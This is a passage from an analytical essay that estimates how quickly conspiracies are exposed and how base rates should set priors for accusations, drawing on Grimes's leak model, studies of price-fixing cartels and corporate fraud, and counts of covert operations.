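Some plots consist of a single act and need no further work to maintain. If the group recruits nobody afterwards, the number of people who could talk falls as its members die. Grimes included this case in 2016 but got the mathematics wrong. He put the shrinking number of conspirators into a formula meant for a constant number, in effect assuming that the group had always been as small as it was at the end.

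For 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40 and a *p* of 5 × 10⁻⁶, he found that the chance of exposure rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. But *L* is the chance that the secret has already come out, so it cannot fall over time. Three days after the paper appeared, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016) pointed this out on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, comparing it to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life.

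Grimes agreed, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) followed in March. It adds up the risk over the whole period, using the number of conspirators alive at each moment:

*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ *φ*(*s*) d*s*)

With this formula, the chance of exposure for the 5,000 conspirators never falls, and it levels off at a little over one half as the last of them die. Grimes had also written that the chance of exposing a one-off plot passes 5 per cent at around 650 participants. He changed this figure to 1,328 participants for exposure within ten years.

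Grimes kept his conclusions because his results for the moon landing and the other theories assumed a constant number of people. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, defended him on the same grounds. Another reader, Martin Robbins, replied that the conclusions survived only because Grimes had not tested any theory over a period long enough for deaths to matter. The economist Richard Tol thought three cases were too few to support any conclusion, while Bauch said that three estimates were better than none. Bauch is right that the correction does not change the 3.68-year figure, but it does not bring the estimates closer together either. For a plot of a thousand people, estimates that differ by a factor of 60 are not much better than none.

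### Small closed groups

Ross observes that several famous conspiracy theories need only a few conspirators. A handful of CIA officers could have arranged Kennedy's murder, with Allen Dulles, a former director of the agency, steering the Warren Commission away from them. A small team of agents could have hidden their part in the Oklahoma City bombing. President Bush and a few associates could have known that the 11 September attacks were coming and let them happen. Ross does not defend these theories, but points out that the argument from loose lips cannot refute them.

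Keeley would reply that such a plot has to grow to explain why investigators found nothing. Ross answers that conspirators can mislead investigators without recruiting them, which also counts against Boudry. Even if 100 people had taken part, Grimes's lowest *p* gives only a 4 per cent chance of exposure in 100 years. The chance would take 7,327 years to reach 95 per cent, as the table shows.

Those figures assume that the group replaces members who die. If it recruits nobody, the corrected formula never reaches 95 per cent. For 100 conspirators aged 40, the chance that the secret ever comes out through one of them is under 2 per cent at the lowest *p* and a little over half at the highest. Decades of silence from a group this small might therefore be weak evidence against the plot, or almost none.

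Other theories cannot be reduced to a few conspirators in this way. Ross estimates that about 150,000 scientists published on climate change between 1991 and 2015, and nearly all agreed that humans are causing it. Even if only half were lying, that would be 75,000 conspirators, and at Grimes's lowest *p* the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent in about 11 years. Hiding a flat Earth would require rival governments with space programmes to cooperate. Holocaust denial would require tens of thousands of witnesses to have lied, along with the four governments that prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

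The relevant number is therefore the size of the smallest group that could have done what the theory alleges, including anyone who would inevitably have found out. Sceptics can make almost any theory look ridiculous by counting every employee of the organisations involved, while believers can defend a small plot when challenged about leaks and then return to a version that also involves the newspapers, the courts and the FBI.

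## How quickly real conspiracies are caught: evidence from price-fixing cartels

Grimes estimated a leak rate from three exposed secrets, but economists who study cartels have hundreds to work with. A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices, share out customers or rig bids. American law treats this as a conspiracy, and the members depend on secrecy because discovery can bring fines, lawsuits and prison. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013.

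Cartels are also easier to date than most conspiracies, because the official record of a case usually gives the cartel's start and end dates. The start date is often only the earliest one investigators can prove, or one they negotiated with the defendants, so many cartels probably lasted longer than the record shows.

### The birth-and-death model

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used these dates to estimate the chance that the authorities catch a cartel in any given year. In their birth-and-death model, new cartels form at random at a steady average rate, *θ* a year. Each cartel has the same risk of ending, *λ* a year, however long it has lasted. The model assumes that cartels end only because the authorities catch them. The probability that a cartel lasts more than *t* years is then exp(−*λt*), and the average duration is 1/*λ*, so shorter average durations imply a higher risk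 of getting caught.

Bryant and Eckard found that the cartels in their 184 American cases lasted 5.2 to 7.3 years on average, depending on how start dates known only to the year were treated. Dividing one by these averages gives a yearly rate of ending, *λ*, between 0.137 and 0.192. The chance that a cartel ends within one year is 1 − exp(−*λ*), or 13 to 17 per cent, which Bryant and Eckard describe as an upper limit on the chance of getting caught.

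The model also gives the average number of cartels running at any moment, which is *θ*/*λ*. A new cartel formed about every 54 days, which implies that between 35 and 50 were running at a time. This counts only the cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so we can't use it to estimate the total number.

Other economists have since applied the model elsewhere. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applies it to the European Union. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) uses cases decided by the Spanish competition authority, which published the paper without endorsing it. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) gives the first estimate for Peru.

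| Place | Cartels in the sample | Period of the cases | Average duration | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 184 | 1961–88 | 5.2–7.3 years | 13–17% |
| European Union | 86 | 1969–2007 | 7.5–7.8 years | About 13% |
| Spain | 70 | 2011–18 | 9.4 years | 10.7% |
| Peru | 44 | 1992–2024 | 3.5 years | 25% (range 18–31%) |

The model treats any short recorded duration as a sign of fast detection, whatever the real reason, so its estimates don't show that Peru is twice as good as Spain at catching cartels. If investigators could prove only the last year of a ten-year cartel, they would seem to have caught it within a year. Galano and García Oré warn against ranking countries by such estimates. When they split their sample, the estimate was 61 per cent a year under Peru's 1991 competition law and 17 per cent under its 2008 replacement. They attribute the gap to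 shorter recorded durations under the old law and do not treat it as evidence of better policing.

Better policing can even lower the estimated rate of detection. If the authorities become stricter, the least stable cartels may break up at once, leaving the more stable ones to be found later. The average duration of exposed cartels then rises for a while, and a model that assumes a constant risk of detection wrongly shows detection slowing.

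### What 15 per cent a year would mean

Suppose for now that every cartel has a 15 per cent chance of coming to light each year. The share still hidden after *t* years is 0.85 to the power *t*, which is 44 per cent after five years, 20 per cent after ten and 4 per cent after twenty. Half would come to light within about four years and three months.

These shares are the likelihood ratios for "no proof so far", 1 − *F*. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the local cement companies have been fixing prices for the past decade. If nobody has found proof in that time, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 per cent. Ten years without proof would be good evidence that the companies are innocent, but one year would barely change the odds.

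### Why the figure does not cover all cartels

The builder's calculation is wrong if most cartels never come to light. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration...*, point out that a cartel can also end because its members fall out or a new competitor undercuts them. Let *c* be the probability that a cartel collapses in a given year, and *d* the probability that the authorities discover it while it is running. The cartel survives the year with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*). We can estimate this product from the durations of exposed cartels, but not *c* and *d* separately.

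In one imaginary country, cartels never collapse and the authorities discover 15 per cent of them each year. In another, about 14 per cent collapse each year and the authorities discover only 1 per cent. In both countries, 85 per cent of cartels survive each year and those discovered have lasted 6.7 years on average, so an economist with perfect records of the discovered cartels could not tell the countries apart.

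Yet the first country eventually catches every cartel, while the second catches only one in fifteen if we assume, as Harrington and Wei do, that cartels that collapse undetected are never discovered later. For the builder, ten years without proof would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 in the first country and 0.95 in the second. The same data therefore fit both a world where the lack of proof is strong evidence of innocence and one where it is almost no evidence.

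This is why 15 per cent can only be an upper limit on *d*, and we can't infer from it how many cartels escape. Harrington and Wei list several economists and lawyers who overlooked this, including Harrington in an earlier paper. One legal brief cited the yearly estimates as evidence that more than two-thirds of such conspiracies go undetected. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?* argues that no reliable estimate of the detection probability exists, since it would require information about cartels that nobody has caught.

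### Which way the bias runs

Economists have also disagreed about whether exposed cartels last longer than undetected ones. Bryant and Eckard suspected that they didn't last as long, because the authorities had ended them early. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that they lasted longer, because a cartel that falls apart after a few months may never attract attention.

Harrington and Wei show that if all cartels face the same risks, the lifespans of exposed cartels give an unbiased estimate of how long all cartels last. Discovery shortens a cartel's life, but the same fraction of surviving cartels is discovered each year, so the exposed ones are a representative sample. Exposure lags are still subject to selection bias, because a cartel that collapses unnoticed never gets an exposure date.

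The durations of exposed cartels are unrepresentative when cartels differ from each other. Suppose that every cartel has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, but half have a 20 per cent chance of being discovered by the authorities each year and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. The easily discovered cartels end sooner and make up most of the records. The exposed cartels would have lasted 4.5 years on average, compared with 6 years for all cartels.

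Suppose instead that each year every cartel has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, but half have a 2 per cent chance of collapse and half have a 30 per cent chance. Most of the fragile cartels collapse before they are discovered. The exposed cartels would have lasted 12.5 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for all cartels. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether cartels differ more in how easy they are to detect or in how stable they are.

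To estimate the size of the bias, Harrington and Wei studied 224 American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and were later exposed. They considered a wide range of values for the two risks and for how much cartels differ, and gave more weight to the values that best fitted the durations. They concluded that the average duration of exposed cartels could overstate the average for all cartels by up to 10 per cent or understate it by up to 15 per cent. They estimated that a cartel has a 17 per cent chance of ending each year, for any reason.

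The small bias is reassuring only if their starting assumptions are right. They assumed that the average chance of discovery was at least 2.5 per cent a year, which rules out a country like the second imaginary one. They also excluded distributions with a substantial group of cartels that almost never collapse or come to light, because the average duration would then be infinite. But people who believe in long-hidden conspiracies have exactly such a group in mind, and data on exposed cartels could hardly reveal it.

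Cartels were legal in Finland for decades and had to register with the government. Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that only 4 per cent of the legal manufacturing cartels ended each year between 1951 and 1990. If illegal American cartels collapsed as rarely, discovery would account for most of the 17 per cent. But secret cartels could collapse much more often, because companies that can meet openly and put their terms in writing probably have fewer reasons to fall out.

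### Catching the same company twice

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied to companies a version of capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish they catch have marks, about a fifth of the population is marked, so the lake holds about 500 fish. The European Commission "marks" a company by catching it in a cartel, and it later catches some of these companies again in another cartel.

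His sample had 492 companies from 110 cases between 1984 and 2005, and the Commission had caught 94 of them more than once. He wrote down each company's record as a row of ones and zeros, one for each year. Suppose a company has the record 1, 0, 1. It must have stayed among the companies that could be caught, escaped in the second year and failed to escape in the third. If the yearly chance of staying in that group is *s* and the chance of capture is *p*, the probability of this record after the first capture is

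*s*(1 − *p*) × *sp*

Ormosi let *p* vary from year to year and looked for the values that made the records most likely. The estimated chance of capture was below 20 per cent in all but three years, and often below 10 per cent. The estimate of *s* was 29 per cent in the year after a capture and 88 per cent in other years, which suggests that many companies reformed, closed or learned to hide better once the Commission had caught them.

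The method separates the chance of capture from the chance of dropping out, which durations cannot do. But it covers only companies that the Commission caught at least once, and Ormosi accepts that companies it never caught were probably harder to catch. He writes in his abstract that fewer than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered, although his estimates are for a single year. García-Verdugo and colleagues mention another criticism, that the method ignores companies that behave honestly for a few years between cartels. The Commission cannot catch a company for price-fixing it has stopped, so counting those years as escapes makes *p* too low.

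### Who gives conspirators away

Many cartels come to light because a member confesses. Under a leniency programme, only the first company to report its cartel escapes punishment, so each member has to worry that another will report first. The American programme was ineffective until 1993, when the Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. According to *Triggering Inspections* (2008), leniency applications were the basis for roughly two-thirds of a recent set of formal accusations in European cartel cases.

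Companies choose which cartels to confess to. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a study of 81 international cartels, describes how the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc did this after it was caught fixing the price of vitamins. It confessed to a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine, which a large rival had refused to join and which no longer had much effect on prices. It kept quiet about a third, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the world market. Confessions therefore differ from the random leaks that Grimes modelled, and the most profitable conspiracies may be the last to come out.

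Studies of corporate fraud provide broader evidence on who exposes wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Nearly all ended in settlements without an admission of guilt, so some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

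Someone other than the company's management or board revealed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees revealed 17 per cent of these, investors who had bet on the share price falling about 15 per cent, and the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, revealed only about 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, 7 per cent. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent.

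The pattern may depend on who has the information and who gains from revealing it. Employees and industry regulators often come across fraud during their ordinary work, as Snowden and Buxtun came across secrets. But speaking up is risky. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15 per cent when somebody else exposed it.

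American law helps to offset these costs by giving people who report fraud against the government between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds, but only 14 per cent of those in other industries.

### How far this applies to state secrets

Most of these incentives are missing or reversed for an official who knows a state secret. No leniency programme offers immunity to the first intelligence officer who tells a newspaper about an illegal programme. Disclosing classified material to the public can itself be a crime, and Snowden has lived in Russia since the United States charged him under the Espionage Act. An official can complain internally or to a congressional committee, but the people who receive the complaint may have to keep it secret too.

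Peru's cartels suggest how much protection from prosecution might matter in getting people to confess. From 1996 the country offered companies immunity from fines if they confessed, but their managers could still face criminal prosecution, and nobody applied. Peru abolished the criminal penalty in 2008, the first application came in 2012, and there were 27 by 2022. Because of the four-year delay, other changes may have contributed. Still, leniency is not very attractive if it leaves a person open to prosecution, and most officials with a secret are offered no leniency at all.

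We should also expect state secrets to last longer for other reasons. A cartel's customers can see prices rising and complain, while people whose telephone records the NSA collected had nothing to notice. Competition authorities can raid a company's offices, but the CIA could withhold its files on Oswald from the official inquiry. Cartels also tend to collapse because members can make money by cheating the others, a problem that a government programme with a budget and a chain of command doesn't have.

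Two differences, however, could make government programmes easier to expose than cartels. The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample averaged about seven member companies, whereas a surveillance programme may need thousands of staff, any of whom might copy the files. Governments also keep archives, which can expose a programme long after it has ended, as the seven surviving boxes of records did for MKUltra.

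The seven confirmed government cases described earlier, from Tuskegee to the concealment about Oswald, had an average exposure lag of about 16 years, which implies a yearly chance of exposure of about 6 per cent in the birth-and-death model. At that rate, 54 per cent of such secrets would still be hidden after ten years, compared with 20 per cent if the yearly chance were 15 per cent. Seven famous cases are a poor sample. Scandals may become famous partly because they lasted so long, so 6 per cent could be too low, though selection bias could also make it too high. Still, the differences in incentives make it unwise to use the 15 per cent figure for a small, classified operation. Ten years without proof should be treated as much weaker evidence against such an accusation than the builder's calculation suggests.

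## How base rates of wrongdoing should set a prior

The builder who suspected the cement companies started from a 20 per cent chance that they were fixing prices, but nobody had measured that number. A measured base rate would be a better starting point, but it has to include undetected wrongdoing.

### The clients of Arthur Andersen

Economists have a fairly good estimate of fraud at large American companies because of the scrutiny that followed the Enron scandal. In October 2001 Enron, an energy company, acknowledged that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was looking into its affairs. Suspicion soon spread to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which checked the accounts of about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. Andersen collapsed, and its clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with reporters and investors betting on a fall in share prices, had strong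 reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

Researchers can observe only the frauds that somebody catches. The share of companies committing fraud is therefore

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught | fraud)

where P(caught | fraud) is the probability that a fraud, once committed, comes to light. Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The rate of exposed fraud among those clients would then be the true rate for all companies. Dividing the exposed rate at other companies by the exposed rate at Andersen's former clients gives the share of frauds that normally come to light.

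Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets over $750 million. They used four measures of misconduct and counted only misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so fear of the new scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting it. The numbers of cases in the table are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

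| Measure | Cases at former Andersen clients | Cases at other companies | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| SEC enforcement over accounts or audits | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |
| Corrected accounts, ignoring clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud of any kind, from shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |

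Dyck and colleagues trust the auditor-exposed frauds and the corrected accounts most, because a new auditor is well placed to find both. Combining the two gives a detection rate of about one third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4 per cent of large companies a year were committing securities fraud that a shareholder lawsuit later exposed. Dividing 3.4 by 0.33 gives the main result, that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 7 to 14 per cent.

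The 10 per cent includes companies that somebody eventually catches, so a clean record is evidence of honesty, but only mild evidence. If the usual detectors have had a chance to find wrongdoing and found none, the likelihood ratio is about two thirds, and the probability falls from 10 per cent to about 7.

### How far to trust the 10 per cent

The comparison fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. Many people would assume it anyway, because a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Four of the measures count only misconduct that somebody exposed, so they would miss any fraud that Andersen had helped to hide. The other four use formulas that predict manipulation from a company's published accounts.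 From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, misconduct came to light at statistically similar rates in both groups, which would be surprising if Andersen's clients had been in unusually crooked lines of business.

It is much harder to believe that the scrutiny exposed every fraud. By one estimate, in about a quarter of cases the partner who had run the audit at Andersen moved to another firm and took the client along. New auditors also had little chance of finding some kinds of securities fraud. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. Such failures to disclose another illegal act made up 35 per cent of the cases in an earlier dataset by Dyck and colleagues. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the usual detection rate is lower than one third and the true rate of fraud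 is higher than 10 per cent. This is why Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the additional cases were real. Lawyers and regulators may have accused former Andersen clients of things they would have overlooked elsewhere, and the companies settled the lawsuits without a verdict. If a third of the cases against former Andersen clients were baseless and all other cases were sound, the detection rate would be one half and the yearly rate of fraud would be just under 7 per cent.

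The one-third figure also relies heavily on the corrected accounts, which supply 168 of its 189 cases and which Dyck and colleagues say do not measure fraud. If they had used the 47 per cent detection rate from the shareholder lawsuits, the result would have been 7.2 per cent. They had a good reason not to, because many of the frauds in those lawsuits are the kind a new auditor would miss. But a reader could reasonably start with a prior of 7 per cent instead of 10.

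The rate also varies with the economy. By the same method, it was 14.6 per cent in 2000–01, at the end of a long boom, and 7 per cent in 2004–05. The rate may not hold today, because Congress tightened the rules in 2002 and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether this reduced fraud. Other researchers mostly report higher figures, partly because they count different things. In one survey, finance chiefs said that 18 per cent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. By one statistical model, 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their companies' accounts.

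### Counting covert operations

Researchers have to count the secret programmes they can find in archives, because no similar accident has put a fifth of a government's programmes under sudden scrutiny. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used the US National Archives, several presidential libraries and other collections to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones. According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the book by other scholars, 39 per cent of the covert attempts removed the leaders they targeted, compared with 66 per cent of the overt ones.

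The United States acted secretly in about nine out of ten of its attempts to replace a government. People who dismissed such plots during the Cold War as too melodramatic to be real were badly mistaken. But a base rate requires the number of opportunities as well as the count of 64 covert attempts. If there were about 120 other countries on average over those 43 years, the United States began one covert attempt for every 80 or so country-years. The chance that it began one against a randomly chosen country in a given year was a little over 1 per cent.

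O'Rourke argues that American leaders considered regime change only where they had a lasting disagreement with a government and saw a plausible local alternative to it. A country that met both conditions should therefore have had a higher prior than 1 per cent, but nobody can work out how much higher without counting the countries that met them and were left alone.

The count misses a great deal because it covers only one country and one type of operation. It leaves out, for example, secret attempts to change a government's policy or to stop it from building weapons. It also includes only operations that left documents an outsider could find, with no correction for the rest. But Rovner and colleagues note that some of the operations in Eastern Europe may have aimed only to make Soviet control more expensive, so a few of the 64 may not have been attempts at regime change.

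A high share of American attempts at regime change were secret, but this does not mean that Americans were behind a high share of the world's coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. O'Rourke lists 25 successful covert operations, and not all of those were coups. Someone who heard in 1965 that a general had seized power somewhere, and knew nothing else, should have thought American involvement possible but unlikely.

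### Suspicion in corrupt countries

Conspiracy beliefs tend to be more common in more corrupt countries. Alper (2023), in *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries*, found this relationship in four studies, each covering 21 to 25 countries. Cordonier and Cafiero (2024), in *Public sector corruption is fertile ground for conspiracy beliefs*, found it again in 26 countries, after allowing for differences in democracy, press freedom, unemployment, murder rates, inequality and human development. They suggest that corruption makes conspiracy theories "less implausible to the public".

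If so, people may be being sensible, since a higher prior for an accusation of bribery is correct where officials often take bribes. Two of Alper's studies fit this explanation. Less educated people believed more conspiracy theories than more educated people did, but only in countries with little corruption, perhaps because educated people in corrupt countries also had good grounds for suspicion. The other two studies did not find this pattern, so the support is weak.

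These studies cannot supply a prior, because they measure how much people suspect, not how often their suspicions are right. Even the corruption figures can be partly opinion. Cordonier, Cafiero and Bronner (2021) found that three national characteristics accounted for more than 70 per cent of the differences in conspiracy belief among 22 countries, but one of the three was the perceived level of corruption. With so few countries, searching for the best combination of characteristics can also produce a close fit partly by chance.

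National conditions explain little of why one person is more suspicious than another. *Free from conspiracies* (Siemiątkowski, Gkinopoulos and Bilewicz, 2025) analysed how strongly 6,353 people in 36 countries agreed that the official version of events very often hides the truth. People in freer countries, which also tend to be less corrupt, agreed less on average. But only about 8 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries. The rest was among people who live under the same government and so face the same base rate of official wrongdoing.

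People may also apply a base rate where it does not belong. In a second dataset from 52 countries, Siemiątkowski and colleagues found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracies was also higher in less free countries, although the questions did not mention governments. The clearest case would be a claim about the whole world. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* reports polls in six European countries that included the claim that somebody has deliberately hidden human contact with aliens. That claim cannot be true in one country and false in another, so a local bribery scandal is almost no evidence for it, even though the scandal is a good reason to suspect the next local contract.

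### From a kind of wrongdoing to a named scheme

O'Rourke's case studies show that, in the early years of the Cold War, the United States secretly tried to overthrow communist rule in Albania and Ukraine but not in Yugoslavia. Someone who knew of its covert efforts in Eastern Europe might have wrongly inferred that Yugoslavia was also a target. Evidence that institutions of a certain kind do wrong can still leave a specific accusation against one of them improbable.

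Suppose a blogger accuses a large American manufacturer of fraud, claiming that it is inflating this year's sales with fake orders through a named distributor in Singapore, and that the finance director and the head of sales run the scheme. Each row of the table adds a detail. The first two probabilities come from Dyck and colleagues, who estimate that each year 2.5 per cent of large companies commit severe misreporting of a kind auditors can detect. The remaining shares are guesses.

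| Claim | Share of the previous claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The company is committing some securities fraud this year | | 10% |
| The fraud is severe misreporting that an auditor could detect | One quarter | 2.5% |
| The company is inflating its sales, not hiding debts or costs | One half | 1.25% |
| It does this with fake orders through the named distributor | One fifth | 0.25% |
| The two named executives run the scheme | Two fifths | 0.1% |

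The prior for the full accusation is about 1 in 1,000, and the guesses behind it are generous, because a large company may have hundreds of distributors. A person who says "companies like this commit fraud all the time" has defended only the first row. People often skip the next four steps when they argue about conspiracy theories. They show that intelligence agencies have run illegal programmes, or that drug companies have hidden bad results, and then treat a story about one particular agency or drug as likely.

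The gap persists when evidence of wrongdoing arrives. Suppose the SEC opens an investigation into the manufacturer without saying why, and that this is ten times as probable if the company is committing fraud of any kind as if it is honest. The odds of some fraud rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or a probability of about 53 per cent. But the blogger's story still accounts for only one hundredth of that, so its probability is about half of 1 per cent. The investigation would make fraud more likely than not but leave the story very improbable, even though many people would say it had vindicated the blogger.

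The Japanese company Olympus, for example, hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years through bad acquisitions and accounting tricks. Someone who accused it in 2000 of inventing sales would have been right that it was deceiving investors but wrong about the method.

Leaving details out of an accusation raises its prior probability. The exposed frauds that Dyck and colleagues used to calculate the 10 per cent lasted about two years each, so if hidden frauds last as long, roughly 5 per cent of large companies begin one each year. At that rate, more than 40 per cent of large companies would have committed fraud at some time in the past ten years if all were equally at risk, and fewer if the same companies kept offending. The claim that a big company has "done something crooked at some point" is a weak accusation because it is likely to be true of any big company.

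The blogger's accusation deserves attention despite its low prior. To reach even odds, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. A set of genuine invoices for goods that never left the factory, signed by the two executives, could easily be that strong, since honest companies almost never produce such invoices. Ross's lottery winner overcomes a far lower prior by checking her numbers. A precise accusation is also easier to check than a vague one, such as that the company is "rotten", because someone can find out whether the distributor received the goods.

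Details can be evidence when an outsider would have trouble inventing them. If an anonymous letter correctly gives the number of an unpublished bank account, its author probably has inside knowledge. Details that nobody can verify make a story more vivid, and so perhaps more convincing, but less likely to be true.

The probabilities of rival accusations, like the theories about who killed Kennedy, also can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose six websites each name a different pair of executives as the only people behind the fake orders. A reader who finds each story 30 per cent likely has given them a total probability of 180 per cent. The same limit applies to rival claims about the method. At various times the United States tried to shape the government of the Dominican Republic by assassination, supporting a coup, backing dissidents, secretly helping candidates in elections and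 open intervention. Someone who rightly suspected an American plot there could still have been wrong about the method.

### Choosing the cases to count

The manufacturer belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of fraud: large listed companies, companies in its industry, companies in a boom or a slump, and companies that somebody has accused. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem, and no formula solves it.

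Accusations against the National Security Agency show how much the choice of reference class can matter. Before 2013, critics had accused the agency of putting back doors in at least three cryptographic standards: the Digital Signature Algorithm, the NIST elliptic curves and Dual_EC_DRBG. Only the accusation about Dual_EC_DRBG has turned out to be right, so the rate for accusations of this type against this agency is one in three. A sceptic might instead use all accusations of secret wrongdoing against anybody, of which an unknown but surely much smaller share are true. A believer might count only the accusations that came with a demonstration of exactly how the back door would work. Only the Dual_EC_DRBG accusation did, so the rate for that class is 100 per cent.

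A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely, but it usually contains too few examples to yield a reliable rate. One compromise is to start with the rate in a broad class and let the narrow class pull it up or down according to its size:

prior = (*mb* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*)

Here *b* is the rate in the broad class, *n* is the number of cases in the narrow class and *k* is how many of those were true. The weight given to the broad rate, measured in cases, is *m*. Suppose 5 per cent of technical accusations about back doors are true and *m* is 20. The three accusations against the NSA, one of them true, then give a prior of (1 + 1) / (20 + 3), or about 9 per cent. The believer's class of one gives 2 / 21, or about 10 per cent. If there had been 300 accusations against the NSA and 100 had been true, the prior would be about 32 per cent. Both the 5 per cent and the 20 are judgements,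 but a reader who writes them down can see where a disagreement comes from.

A fact that defines the reference class is already reflected in the base rate, so it should not also count as separate evidence. For example, if the prior is the rate of fraud among companies whose auditors have resigned, counting the resignation again would exaggerate the case for fraud.

The three accusations against the NSA are also the ones that people still talk about, and there may have been dozens of others that everyone forgot. Lists of conspiracy theories that came true have the same problem, because they omit the total number of theories. A list of 30 means a success rate of 30 per cent if there were 100 theories, but only 0.3 per cent if there were 10,000. Hagen points out that people who say conspiracies usually fail don't know the total number of conspiracies, because nobody can count the ones that are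 still hidden.

Dyck and colleagues could estimate a rate because they began with all large companies, including those that nobody had accused. But the share of companies that commit fraud is not the same as the share of accusations that are true. If accusers have good reasons for choosing their targets, the accused will be more likely than the average company to be guilty, but accusers may also have bad reasons. In the United States, specialist lawyers routinely sue companies after a large fall in the share price and then search the financial reports for misstatements. For their earlier dataset, Dyck and colleagues excluded lawsuits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, because many such claims have no merit.

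Officials record each complaint to a regulator before anyone knows the outcome, which may make complaint files a better source for estimating the share of accusations that are true. Somebody would still have to establish which complaints were right. The SEC failed to act on six substantive complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff, who was running an enormous fraud, so counting rejected complaints as false would have misclassified all six.

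### Are conspiracies too common for low priors?

Dentith thinks people set these priors too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies occur. The evidence on fraud, cartels and covert operations supports the premise that conspiracies are common. Securities fraud is a conspiracy whenever two or more people plan it in secret, so if a tenth of large companies commit it each year, conspiracies are an ordinary part of business.

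The usual reply is that real conspiracies, such as executives overstating profits or officials taking bribes, are mostly unlike the theories in circulation, such as the claims about hidden aliens that pollsters ask about. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* draws this distinction in discussing an earlier experiment, in which participants read accusations about a new metro line in Amsterdam. The accusations were that the city council had diverted part of the budget and that councillors had taken money from construction companies. If true, these would be conspiracies, but they would also be everyday corruption, which differs from the typical conspiracy theory "in scope, plausibility, official endorsement, and psychological interest". The article also cites evidence that believing in corruption and believing in conspiracy theories are psychologically distinct,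 but that evidence is about believers and cannot show which accusations are true.

The reply is circular if researchers choose their examples using a definition that includes falsehood. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* points out that some define conspiracy theories as "typically false". The warning about Dual_EC_DRBG circulated for six years before there was proof, but it would not have appeared in an opinion poll.

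Dentith's argument is strongest for the general claim that some group is secretly up to no good. It gives much less support to a detailed accusation, as the table about the manufacturer shows. The reply is strongest against theories that resemble no confirmed case. Each theory's prior should therefore be based on the real conspiracies it resembles in size, motive and method. An accusation that a mayor sold a road contract resembles thousands of proven cases, so its prior should be substantial. A theory that doctors in every country invented a disease resembles none of them, so its prior should be far below 1 per cent, although nobody can say exactly how far.

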